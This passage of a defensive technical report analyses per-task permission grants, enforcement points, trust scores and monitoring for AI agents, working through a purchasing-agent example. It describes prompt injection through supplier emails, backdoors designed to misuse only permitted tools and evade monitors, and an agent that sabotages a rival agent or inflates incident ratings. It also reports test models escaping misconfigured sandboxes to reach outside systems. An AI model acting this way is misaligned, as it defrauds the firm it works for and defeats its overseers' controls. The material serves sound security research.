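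The manufacturer may not need a model to set permissions. Its agent repeats a few kinds of task, so a clerk could write a fixed grant for each kind, with blanks for the supplier, the order number and the amount. Unlike a model, a fixed grant can't have a trigger or follow instructions in an email. Fixed grants suit an assistant with open-ended work much less well, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. The automatic methods are worth their extra risk for that kind of assistant.

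### An inventory, risk labels and a trusted task

All of these methods need a correct list of tools, and firms don't always have one. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 in repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. AgenTRIM builds its list automatically by searching the agent's code for possible tools, prompting the agent to use each one in an isolated environment, and writing a new description based on what the tool did. Across 500 test agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, it listed no nonexistent tools and missed 0.3% of the real ones. Replacing the descriptions also removed hidden instructions that had led agents to call additional tools, and the success rate of that attack fell to zero in the tests. A tool that behaves well during the trial and badly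 later would presumably pass, for the same reason a backdoored model does.

Risk labels call for more judgement. Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people label every tool by whether its effects could be reversed, whether outsiders could see them and whether it transferred value, and used the higher label when the two disagreed. Changing a supplier's account number is the usual first step in stealing a payment, but this scheme might rate it as medium risk because it alters the firm's own records and someone can change it back. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that labels for single tools miss dangers that come from the order in which an agent uses them. The manufacturer should therefore label the tool for changing account numbers as high-risk and keep it out of any grant that also allows transfers.

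The estimate also needs to be based on a task description that an attacker can't write. IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, describes a gap between what users believe they have authorised and the instructions that reach the agent. Progent's tests assume that the opening request is honest, which is reasonable when an employee types it. But many of the purchasing agent's tasks begin with an email from a supplier, so the request is itself untrusted text. An attacker could get the agent permission to make payments by sending an email headed "Invoice, please pay".

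The manufacturer can avoid this by defining the task from its own records. A payment task would begin only when the purchasing system showed an open order and the warehouse had recorded the delivery, and the grant would take the supplier and the maximum amount from those records. The email would then be used only for comparison with them. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* similarly advises linking a task to its origin by attaching the agent's identity and the context of the user who started the work to every tool call, so that the enforcement point can identify the user the agent is acting for.

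## Enforcing and withdrawing permissions while the agent works

A task grant has no effect unless something enforces it. The easiest method is to rely on the agent itself, by instructing or training it to use only the access its task requires. Two studies from 2026 measured how well this works.

### Training an agent to restrain itself

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced the ToolPrivBench benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have narrow privileges and three have broad ones. They made the narrow tools sometimes fail with temporary errors, such as connection errors. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns, before it had tried all three narrow ones.

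The rates ranged from below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Connection errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. If the supplier lookup keeps timing out, the purchasing agent might similarly export the whole supplier list to find one address.

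Ordinary safety training doesn't stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harm score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, though less once the tools began to fail. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better, with little loss of general ability, but Qwen3-8B still made such choices in 27.0% of scenarios.

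Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in a working terminal and a set of connected services. Some of these tasks do require broad access, so the model had to learn how much each one needs. The training software scores every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: writing, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. If z is the highest score on each during a run, and z_req is what the task requires, the excess is

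Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

for each kind separately, and the reward falls as Δ grows. On 500 tasks held out of training, safe success (finishing the task correctly without excess authority) rose from 64.36% to 98.48% of runs.

Most of that rise came from tasks that the original model failed to finish. The trained model had 988 more safe runs out of 2,896, of which 109 came from the fall in excess-authority events, from 132 to 23. Tu and Tu trained three copies and reported the best one, which scored 97.6% on a smaller test set, while the other two scored about 86%. The restraint didn't carry over to ToolPrivBench under its default instructions, where the rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Another 400 training tasks, half modelled on that benchmark, lowered it to 38.1%. Tu and Tu conclude that such training can't replace permission gates.

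All these figures come from models that nobody had tampered with. If a model has a backdoor, restraint training rewards its behaviour only on the training tasks, which don't contain the trigger, so the triggered behaviour may survive, as it did in the Sleeper Agents experiment. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the restraint. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's compliance is only probable, that it leaves no record of a policy decision, and that training optimises a proxy for what the operator wants. Restraint is still useful because a restrained agent makes fewer calls that the enforcement point must refuse, and the remaining refusals are more likely to indicate a problem.

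### One payment from identity to expiry

Suppose the purchasing system has matched the €48,000 invoice to an open order and a recorded delivery, and starts a payment task. The agent first proves its identity with its own cryptographic key, which the firm has registered under a named owner. Proving its identity should not by itself give the agent access to anything. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping identity separate from the authority to act, because a start-up credential that also unlocks tools becomes a universal key.

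The firm's software then attaches the task grant. In *The Agent Access Model*, a vendor's account from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes grants that come from approved templates, one for each kind of task. The software narrows the template to what the person or system that started the task may do. Nothing that happens during the task can widen the grant.

After reading the email, the order and the supplier's record, the agent writes a tool call for the transfer. The enforcement point intercepts the call and compares the payee and amount with the grant. In Silverlock's design, the enforcement point first makes a fixed copy of the request, then checks and sends that exact copy. This closes a gap in DPoP, a standard that ties a credential to a key. DPoP's proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the body, which would usually contain a payment's amount and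 account number.

The enforcement point obtains a credential for the bank tool and attaches it to the request only after the check. The model never receives the credential, so no injected instruction can make the model reveal it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, also a vendor's account, recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. If the payment task takes two minutes, even a 15-minute credential would remain valid for 13 minutes after the task ends. The enforcement point should therefore also refuse any call from a task that has closed, and a credential for transfers should work only once.

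The bank tool carries out the transfer, and the enforcement point writes a log entry. Microsoft advises customers to record the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time, and a number that links the entry to related ones in other systems. The model's own report of its actions can't replace this entry, because whatever corrupted the action could also corrupt the report. When the task ends, the grant expires, and the agent keeps its identity but has no permissions.

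An operator can enforce permissions at several points, and Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off at each, between information about the task and resistance to bypass. A check close to the model has the most information about the task, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A check at the bank is hard to bypass, but the bank usually sees only a valid credential and can't tell which invoice the payment is for. The researchers recommend using several layers. The manufacturer could, for example, check the payee against the order before the call leaves the firm and set a daily limit at the bank.

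### Checking every call

A single check at start-up runs before the agent has read anything, so before most triggers can have appeared. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that relies on stored access approvals. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the firm connected without a proper review. The agent keeps using its old permissions, and the attacker reaches account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

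Permissions can also become outdated without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorisation decay for this problem, in which a credential may still be valid after its task has finished or the user has changed the instructions. A call that was appropriate as the first step of a task may no longer be appropriate by the fiftieth. Microsoft adds that each receiving system should repeat the check, because a single system that assumes another has already done it weakens the whole chain.

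Checking each call also lets the enforcement point take earlier calls into account. Silverlock proposes a "Trust Ratchet", a rule that removes permissions after certain events and never restores them during the task. The purchasing agent might start with permission to email the supplier about a missing order number, and lose it when it opens the supplier's bank details. The enforcement point holds back the bank details until every component has confirmed the new restriction, because an email already in progress could otherwise leak them. The operator lists the triggering events beforehand, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. Silverlock notes that a broad ratchet will also refuse harmless work.

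### Less authority for sub-agents

If the purchasing agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions should be a subset of the purchasing agent's, and normally a much smaller one. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent that has a valid credential for payments, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The bank can confirm who is calling but can't tell that the request began with a stranger's email.

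One remedy is a macaroon, a credential to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. The purchasing agent could add "this attachment only, reading only, five minutes" to its own credential and give the restricted version to the sub-agent. The service that receives it has to interpret each restriction, but Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no shared vocabulary for them yet.

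Permission checks have to cover what a sub-agent has done as well as what it is allowed to do. In Silverlock's design, the parent and all its sub-agents share one ratchet, so if a sub-agent reads bank details, the parent loses outside email too. Without this rule, an agent could avoid losing permissions by delegating the sensitive reading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, and they would bar agents from changing their own privileges.

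### Shells, browsers and leaking boundaries

These checks work best when a tool does one thing and has clear arguments. A shell, which runs typed commands, is harder to check because it can start almost any program on the machine. *AgentWall* (2026) sorts commands into those to allow, those to refuse and those that need a person's consent. In its published tests, it handled all but one command as intended, and that error was a safe one: it refused to delete a test folder instead of asking. But the tests covered only a handful of known commands, and an agent can make the same change to a file in many ways. An agent that is barred from running a delete command may still be able to empty the file with an editor.

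Using a model to judge commands doesn't close the gap either. Tu and Tu cite figures for the automatic permission mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In an outside stress test, it missed up to 81%, and 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier.

Limiting what any command can reach is safer. An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts access to files and processes, and network rules restrict connections, including those made by programs that the agent's commands start. Neither can check whether an email or a payment suits the task. The purchasing agent doesn't need a shell, so the manufacturer should leave it out.

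Isolation also has to work as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The isolation around the tests was misconfigured. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, so isolation can fail for months before anyone notices. An operator can test for this by running a simple program that tries forbidden connections from inside the environment, before the agent starts and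 after every change to the network.

When an agent operates a browser or computer by clicking, the enforcement point receives a position on the screen, with no payee or amount to compare with the grant. Network rules can restrict which sites the agent visits, but they usually can't allow it to read a page while blocking it from submitting a form there, because the traffic is encrypted. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, mentions a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. That mode would work for looking up a supplier's address but not for paying through a bank's website. For payments, the manufacturer should use a tool with fixed fields, even if someone has to build one on top of the website.

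### Tasks whose needs change

A task can turn out to need more permissions than the agent was granted. For example, an agent paying an invoice may find that a third of the goods arrived broken, so it now needs to issue a claim and change the payment. Microsoft advises raising the agent's privileges for a limited time and then returning them to the minimum. Silverlock instead proposes ending the task and starting a newly authorised one in a fresh environment.

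As with follow-up requests, starting afresh keeps hostile text from influencing the new permissions, but the agent loses what it had learned. Any protected data carried over also keeps its restrictions. This trade-off seems worthwhile for a payment, but may not be for a coding agent three hours into a repair. The Frontier Model Forum lists adaptive least privilege as an open research question, partly because much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, where repeatedly granting and revoking permissions disrupts the work.

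Repeated refusals are poor evidence that a grant is too narrow. AWS warns against widening permissions after access errors without checking whether the access was legitimate, and Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. He would use the log to propose changes to the template. A person would review these changes, and they would apply only to later tasks.

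### Withdrawing permissions when behaviour changes

A grant sets what the agent may do, assuming it works normally. An operator can cut permissions during a task if the agent starts to behave unusually, but this requires a record of its usual behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical agent whose response time over 30 days averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from the average, so a reading of 280 sets off an alert and one of 230 doesn't. *KYA* (2026) compares the number of events in the current minute with the rate over the past hour and alerts an operator when the ratio is too high.

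Moving baselines of this kind are poor at detecting slow drift because they move with the agent. If the response time rose by 2 milliseconds a day, it would stay only about 30 milliseconds above its 30-day average, within the limit, although after three months it would be 180 milliseconds slower. The manufacturer should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from testing, and accept that legitimate model updates will set off alarms.

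*AgentCap* (2026) turns anomalies into a trust score t between 0 and 1. After a normal call the score rises to t + r(1 − t), and after an anomalous one it falls to t(1 − d). An anomaly is either a refused call or a completed one that the host system marks as abnormal. With the default settings (a starting score of 0.8, r = 0.01 and d = 0.3), three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second and is put in a sandbox after the third. In a test of 23 settings, the agent was sandboxed after anywhere from 1 to 10 anomalies, so the protection depends heavily on settings that the operator has to choose.

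The defaults would not stop an attacker who waits between anomalies. After one anomaly, 79 normal calls bring the score back above 0.8. At six calls per payment, the purchasing agent could send a wrong transfer about once every 14 payments without ever losing permissions. An attacker could also exploit the score to stop the day's payments, because three hostile emails that each provoked a forbidden call would shut the agent down.

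A milder response than a sandbox is often enough. In a scenario from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), monitoring finds that outside text is increasingly influencing a trading agent. The agent then loses the right to execute trades and may only propose small ones for a separate process to carry out. This restriction doesn't require knowing whether the model is confused or poisoned, so it suits faults that nobody can diagnose. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent should lose authority immediately and regain it slowly. The paper tests this rule on a single synthetic system, and none of these schemes comes with evidence from agents working in real firms.

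### Bursts that finish first

An agent can keep making harmful calls until a monitor detects the problem and the old permission stops working. If the agent makes *h* harmful calls per minute, detection takes *d* minutes and the credential keeps working for another *r* minutes, the agent makes about *h* × (*d* + *r*) harmful calls before it loses access. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated agents that suddenly began to perform 12 operations per time step. With a long-lived credential, an agent kept its access for about 246 steps too long and carried out about 2,951 unauthorised operations. Under the paper's proposed scheme, the average was 16 unauthorised operations.

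Sixteen is a great improvement for an agent that reads files, but the purchasing agent can do harm with one call. If a trigger makes it send a transfer to the wrong account, the transfer is complete before any score changes. AgentCap's default settings also remove no permissions after a first anomaly, and the transfer may not register as one, since it uses the usual tool at the usual time for a usual amount.

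Fixed limits do better here than baselines. Suppose the backdoored agent makes one extra transfer after each real one, and the firm normally averages 10 transfers a day with a standard deviation of 3. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at the twentieth transfer, which is the tenth fraudulent one. A grant that allows one transfer per invoice would block the first fraudulent transfer. Withdrawal is therefore most useful against harm that builds up over many calls, such as copying a database record by record. A single action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it runs.

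### What governments and cloud providers recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance that covers nearly every step described so far. The agencies recommend giving agents the minimum privileges for each task, with credentials that expire when the task is done and extra rights that lapse as soon as a sub-task ends. A central policy service should verify identity and permission at each request, and the agent should give a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The agencies also recommend trust scores that fall after anomalies, and rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly.

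The agencies give no measurements of how much their recommendations help. Their recommendation that agents prove they are running expected and unmodified code does less to guard against conditional behaviour than it may appear to. This check would expose a swapped model, but a model that already had a backdoor when the firm installed it would pass every time.

The cloud providers' documents also describe features without measuring results, and the providers are writing about their own products. AWS recommends a fixed limit on the permissions of each agent's role, which holds even if someone changes the agent's policies. It also recommends restricting the regions, times and networks in which a credential works. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with temporary privileges, because creating a new identity for every task would make agents hard to manage. An independent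 review of the AWS, Google and Microsoft agent services by Surapani and colleagues found that they can restrict which kinds of tool an agent calls. But the credentials don't record which user's task justifies a call, and the services don't check a call against the agent's earlier actions. A manufacturer that buys such a service would still have to build its own way to link each payment to its invoice.

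### Latency and staff time

Checking every call adds little delay if the rules are simple and the check runs close to the agent. By the developers' own measurements, a decision takes 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds in *aiAuthZ* (2026) and an average of 0.198 milliseconds in AgentWall. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a check in the cloud, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds for a local check that had to start a separate program each time. Tool calls themselves typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. A check by a language model takes longer, at 150 to 500 milliseconds per call according to *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Even then, the six calls in a payment would take at most three seconds longer, too little for a supplier to notice.

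The harder choice is where to run the check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends running it next to the agent to avoid a network trip at every step, whereas the Five Eyes agencies want a central decision point. A central service is easier to update and audit, but if it fails, every agent has to stop or work unchecked. According to the same paper, issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, and classifying individual data records is the main remaining source of delay.

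Staff time is probably the larger expense, but none of these sources measures it. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter. Microsoft recommends naming an owner for each agent, requiring new approval whenever the workflow changes materially, and regularly practising how to disable an agent and reverse its actions. Templates keep the work manageable because it depends on the number of kinds of task, not the number of tasks. If the manufacturer had 12 templates and spent an hour on each per quarter, the reviews would take 48 hours a year.

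## How much damage per-task limits prevent, and what they leave

A task grant reduces what a faulty agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent behave well. How much the reduction helps depends on when the fault occurs.

### Expected damage

The agent's expected damage over a day is

E = Σ p(a, t) × h(a)

summed over every task t and every action a that the agent can reach during that task. Here p(a, t) is the chance that the agent wrongly takes the action, and h(a) is the harm if it does. A task grant puts some actions out of reach, so their terms drop out of the sum.

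Suppose a random fault gives the purchasing agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending €48,000 to the wrong account in any task where it has the transfer tool. With standing permissions, it has the tool in all 200 daily tasks, so the expected damage is 200 × 0.0001 × €48,000, or €960 a day. With task grants, it has the tool in 10 tasks, so the expected damage is €48 a day. The damage is one twentieth as large because the agent has the tool in one twentieth as many tasks. This ratio holds for any probability and amount of harm, provided both are the same under the two arrangements.

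The improvement for the whole agent is smaller than for transfers alone because the agent needs some other tools more often. Suppose a wrongly sent email is as likely as a wrong transfer and costs €5,000, and half the tasks need the email tool. Task grants then cut expected email damage from €100 to €50 a day, and the total from €1,060 to €98. The total falls about elevenfold, and email accounts for more than half of what is left. Mistaken grants also reduce the benefit. If the estimator grants the transfer tool to four tasks a day that don't need it, the reduction in expected transfer damage drops from 20-fold to about 14-fold.

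*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* does not multiply factors like these into an estimate of harm, because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. That objection applies to the euro amounts above, which are invented, but not to the ratio, where they cancel out. The paper also warns that agents with a common fault don't fail independently. If the trigger is a date, every agent that runs the same model may fail on the same day, and the average loss would then be a poor guide to the loss on the worst day.

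### A trigger tied to payments

Now suppose that a backdoor fires only in payment tasks, in one out of every 1,000, and that the agent then always sends the €48,000 to the attacker. With standing permissions, the expected damage is 10 × 0.001 × €48,000, or €480 a day. Task grants no longer reduce the damage by a factor of 20. It is still €480 a day, because the backdoor fires only in tasks that need the transfer tool.

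Only limits on the payee and amount help here, because they reduce the harm of each bad transfer. Suppose the grant allows one transfer, up to the invoice amount, to the account in the approved supplier record. The worst remaining payment might be one for goods the firm meant to reject. If recovering that money from a known supplier costs €500, the expected damage falls to €5 a day.

| Expected daily damage from transfers | Standing permissions | Transfer tool only in payment tasks | Payee and amount also fixed |
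|---|---|---|---|
| Fault strikes any task at random | €960 | €48 | €0.50 |
| Backdoor fires only in payment tasks | €480 | €480 | €5 |

An attacker can tie a trigger to payments by using wording that appears on invoices. The grant itself might serve as the trigger, since *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists a particular tool description or set of permissions among possible triggers. If the transfer tool appears only in payment tasks, the model can use its presence to recognise when a transfer will succeed. The attacker can also target the largest invoices by choosing a phrase that occurs only on them.

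Task grants do better against a cruder backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a date, after which the agent attempts a transfer in its next task, whatever that is. The enforcement point has a 95% chance of refusing the first attempt, which leaves a warning in the log before any money moves. Someone has to act on it quickly, though, because the agent will probably reach a payment task within hours.

This arithmetic suggests that task grants protect better against random drift than against a backdoor that stays inactive until a task grants the tool it needs, but no experiment has tested this. Drift also isn't always random. If the agent has stored a false note about a "new account for large invoices", the error affects only payments, which need the transfer tool, so withholding that tool from other tasks doesn't prevent it.

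### In-scope harm

Even when permissions are limited to exactly what a task needs, the agent still has some choices. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within those limits. Their example is preference manipulation, in which an attacker gets an agent to favour the attacker's product over other valid options. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses among three approved suppliers and a backdoor makes it prefer the most expensive. If that adds 2% to orders worth €20 million a year, the firm loses €400,000 a year, even though the agent never makes a forbidden call.

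In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested agents that had both a forbidden and a permitted way to do harm. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. An agent could delay the other by lowering the rating of the other's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the rating of its own incident, which was within its assignment.

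Kanchi tested a rule-based monitor and a second model that judged each action before it ran. Both blocked every attempt to touch the other agent's incident. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 in two sets of 40 episodes to at most one. Neither safeguard detected the exaggerated ratings. Enforcement prevented most of the harm in this test because the agents mostly did harm through forbidden actions, but someone training a backdoor could choose permitted ones from the start. For example, the purchasing agent might mark one supplier's invoices as urgent so that the other suppliers are always paid late.

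### Allowed calls that add up

A check that examines each call separately can pass a series of calls that is harmful only in combination. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company's assistant that retrieves internal information, summarises it and communicates with outsiders. Together these steps can leak data even if nobody exploits a vulnerability. Per-task grants are especially prone to this problem if the agent's memory carries over between tasks. Even if both grants were correct for their tasks, the purchasing agent could read a supplier's confidential contract price in one task, save it in its notes and email it to a competitor of that supplier in another.

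Small overpayments also add up. Suppose the manufacturer accepts invoices up to 1% above the purchase order, to allow for freight and rounding. An agent that overpays ten €48,000 invoices a day by the full 1% costs the firm €4,800 a day, or €1.2 million over 250 working days. A monthly ceiling on overpayments would limit the loss, but the enforcement point would have to track the total across tasks. Surapani and colleagues consider this kind of limit on totals unsolved.

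Attacks on real products suggest that excessive permissions are only part of the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues matched 11 such attacks to the security principles they violated. Fewer than half violated least privilege, while most involved insecure information flow, in which data or instructions pass between places that should be separate. These counts don't show how many of the attacks tighter permissions would have stopped, because tighter permissions can also block an attack that began with another weakness.

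### Permissions that combine across agents

Several agents can together do something that none of them could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a way to search for such combinations before the agents start work. It arranges the firm's resources in a tree, from the whole company down to single records. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

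where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Actions within one department are therefore close together, and actions in different divisions are far apart.

The method then draws a map of which agents can influence which. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their actions are far enough apart to reach a threshold set by the firm. By following the arrows, the firm can list everything that an agent might bring about through others. The method flags three situations:

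- An agent can approve another agent's access and also influence what that agent does.
- An agent can influence the one that approves its own access.
- Influence connects parts of the firm that policy requires to be separate.

In the paper's example of a manipulated approval, one agent writes review evidence, and another reads it and decides whether to release a resource to the first. Each agent can reach a distance of at most 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22. This is below the single-agent limit of 0.5, so each agent passes on its own, although the pair fails.

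The manufacturer could have the same problem if its purchasing agent can't release a blocked payment but can write the delivery report that an approvals agent relies on. If a trigger made the purchasing agent write a false report, the approvals agent would release the money while working as intended. The damage formula therefore has to include actions that an agent can get other agents to take.

No experiment has tested the theory, which is illustrated only with an invented company. It does not account for time or the state of the workflow, so it may flag combinations that could never occur in practice. It also assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it. Its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss, which is the main danger with a purchasing agent. The manufacturer could use the method to find pairs of agents to examine more closely,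 but not to estimate what a failure would cost.

### Harm through text alone

An agent with no permissions can still do harm through the text it writes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* considers a chat model that runs locally with no tools, credentials or network access. If the model has a backdoor, it can't delete anything by itself, but it can give its users manipulated text or lead them to disclose information. Progent restricts only tool calls, so Shi and colleagues leave attacks on text output outside its scope.

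False text can also undermine a limit on payees. Suppose the purchasing agent's only task is to summarise the morning's email, and it falsely reports that a supplier has changed banks. If a clerk believes the summary and updates the supplier record, the attacker's account becomes the approved one, and the grant allows every later payment to it. The risk depends on how much people and other agents rely on what the agent writes.

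### Tests on faulty models

Most evidence for per-task permissions comes from tests of prompt injection against models that nobody has tampered with. System designers often exclude tampered models deliberately. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, treats the model as unreliable and open to manipulation but not as malicious. No published experiment appears to compare the damage done by a backdoored or drifted agent with and without per-task permissions, though a few come close.

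In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated a fully compromised model that obeys every hostile instruction and tries every attack in a library, including every variation of each. They gave it 13 tasks and 12 tools, and rated harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool used, with 3 for writing a file, for example, and 10 for sending confidential data outside.

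| Restriction | Runs with any unauthorised effect | Runs with severe harm (8 or more) | Average of the worst harm in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Strict checks on arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions bound to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

A list of allowed tools helped modestly. Most of the improvement came from checking arguments and tying permissions to the task, which fits the reasoning about payees and amounts. The quality of the argument checks also mattered, since a simpler version did no better than the list of tools.

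The percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 13 tasks, so they describe those tasks better than they describe agents in general. The 23% is three tasks, and three false file writes, each rated 3, would produce the average of 0.69. The low average therefore depends on rating every file write as 3, whatever the file contains. If the permitted action in those three tasks were a payment rated 10, the average would be 2.31.

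Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks on each. With task-bound permissions in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of cases and the larger in 84%, and the enforcement point let through 1.3% and 7.7% respectively. But these were ordinary models facing a fixed set of injected instructions, so this part of the study doesn't cover backdoors either.

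In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) ran a model with a backdoor in its weights inside a sandbox. A partial network restriction failed to contain it, but a list of approved destinations succeeded. The backdoor stayed inactive when the tool it needed was absent. Withholding a tool can therefore prevent the harm without producing any refused calls that would alert the operator.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested monitoring on backdoored agents. A monitor outside the model caught every malicious tool call, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%. If that rate applied to whole tasks, the purchasing agent would set off three or four false alarms a day. The malicious calls in these tests stole credentials, which is unrelated to an ordinary request. A wrong payment during a payment task would probably be harder for a monitor to detect.

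Kanchi provides some evidence on conditional behaviour that nobody planted. In a second simulated workplace, two agents prepared software releases on shared machines, and either could cancel the other's work. Three models never did this when their listed options left it out, even though they still had the tool. Kanchi then listed the action, stated its payoff and rewarded the agents for beating each other. GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 episodes. Showing an agent fewer options may therefore make it less likely to take a bad action, as well as making some actions impossible.

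Kanchi doubts that organisations can set permissions this finely, because assignments change every hour and access policies change slowly. The doubt seems reasonable for a large company with thousands of different jobs, but is less convincing for a purchasing agent that repeats a few kinds of task.

There is even less evidence on drift. *ToolFence* (2026) tests its permission system against poisoned memory and attacks that unfold over long tasks, but in both cases an attacker supplies the hostile content. Nobody appears to have retrained an agent on benign data until its behaviour shifted, then measured how much damage its per-task permissions prevented.

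### Prompt injection as a stand-in

The main argument for relying on prompt-injection tests is that an enforcement point with fixed rules blocks a forbidden call whatever caused it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* supports this with a logical model of the attack, in which a hidden fault can't cause destruction through tools unless the agent has the authority to act. A reliable outside check can therefore block that harm however the fault got there.

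The weakness in the argument is that a backdoored agent may make different calls from an injected one. *ToolFence* uses 609 attack cases from AgentDojo. In 524 of them, the attack moves from the task's own tool to another, and in the other 85 it misuses the task's own tool. A defence that stopped only the cross-tool attacks would therefore block 86% of the total. Good results on AgentDojo may be weak evidence that a defence prevents in-scope harm. Someone who builds a backdoor for purchasing agents could make every attack a misuse of the transfer tool.

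Fixed attacks are also easier to stop than attacks designed around a particular defence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) does not treat a low success rate for fixed attacks as proof of robustness. It cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke eight injection defences, with success rates above 50%. Someone training a backdoor can study a published permission system and train the model to make only calls that the system allows.

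Attack success rates also can't be used as the probabilities in the damage formula. They measure how often an attack works once it has begun, not how often a model has a backdoor or how often drift leads to a bad payment. Prompt injection is therefore a fair test of whether an enforcement point refuses calls outside the grant, but a poor guide to how much of a faulty agent's harm would come from such calls.

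The manufacturer can investigate the remaining harm without a backdoored model. It could run a script in place of the model, using copies of its records. For each kind of task, the script would make the most harmful calls the enforcement point allows, including series of calls across several tasks. If the worst result is a payment to an approved supplier for broken goods, the manufacturer knows roughly what a hidden fault could cost it in that task. If the script can pay a stranger, the grant is too broad.

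## Tracing what influenced an output before acting on it

A script can show which harmful payments the enforcement point would allow, but not whether the payment the agent proposed this morning is one of them. To judge that payment, the manufacturer needs to know what led the agent to propose it. The agent's own account is weak evidence, because a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious action (He, Zhu and colleagues, *AttriGuard*, 2026). It is more reliable to change one part of what the agent read and see whether it still proposes the same payment.

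### Deleting one input at a time

The simplest experiment of this kind deletes one part of the context and measures how far the probability of the proposed action falls. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the influence of a part X on an action Y as

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where C is the full context and P(Y | C) is the probability that the model produces Y from it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The log probability of a tool call is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

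Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to pay €48,000. Deleting the user's request lowers the log probability of this call by 0.3, and deleting a supplier's email lowers it by 6.0. With natural logarithms, the payment becomes about 1.35 times less likely without the request (e^0.3) and about 400 times less likely without the email (e^6). If its probability was 90% with everything in place, it is 67% without the request, so the agent would probably have made the payment even if nobody had requested it. Without the email, the probability is 0.2%.

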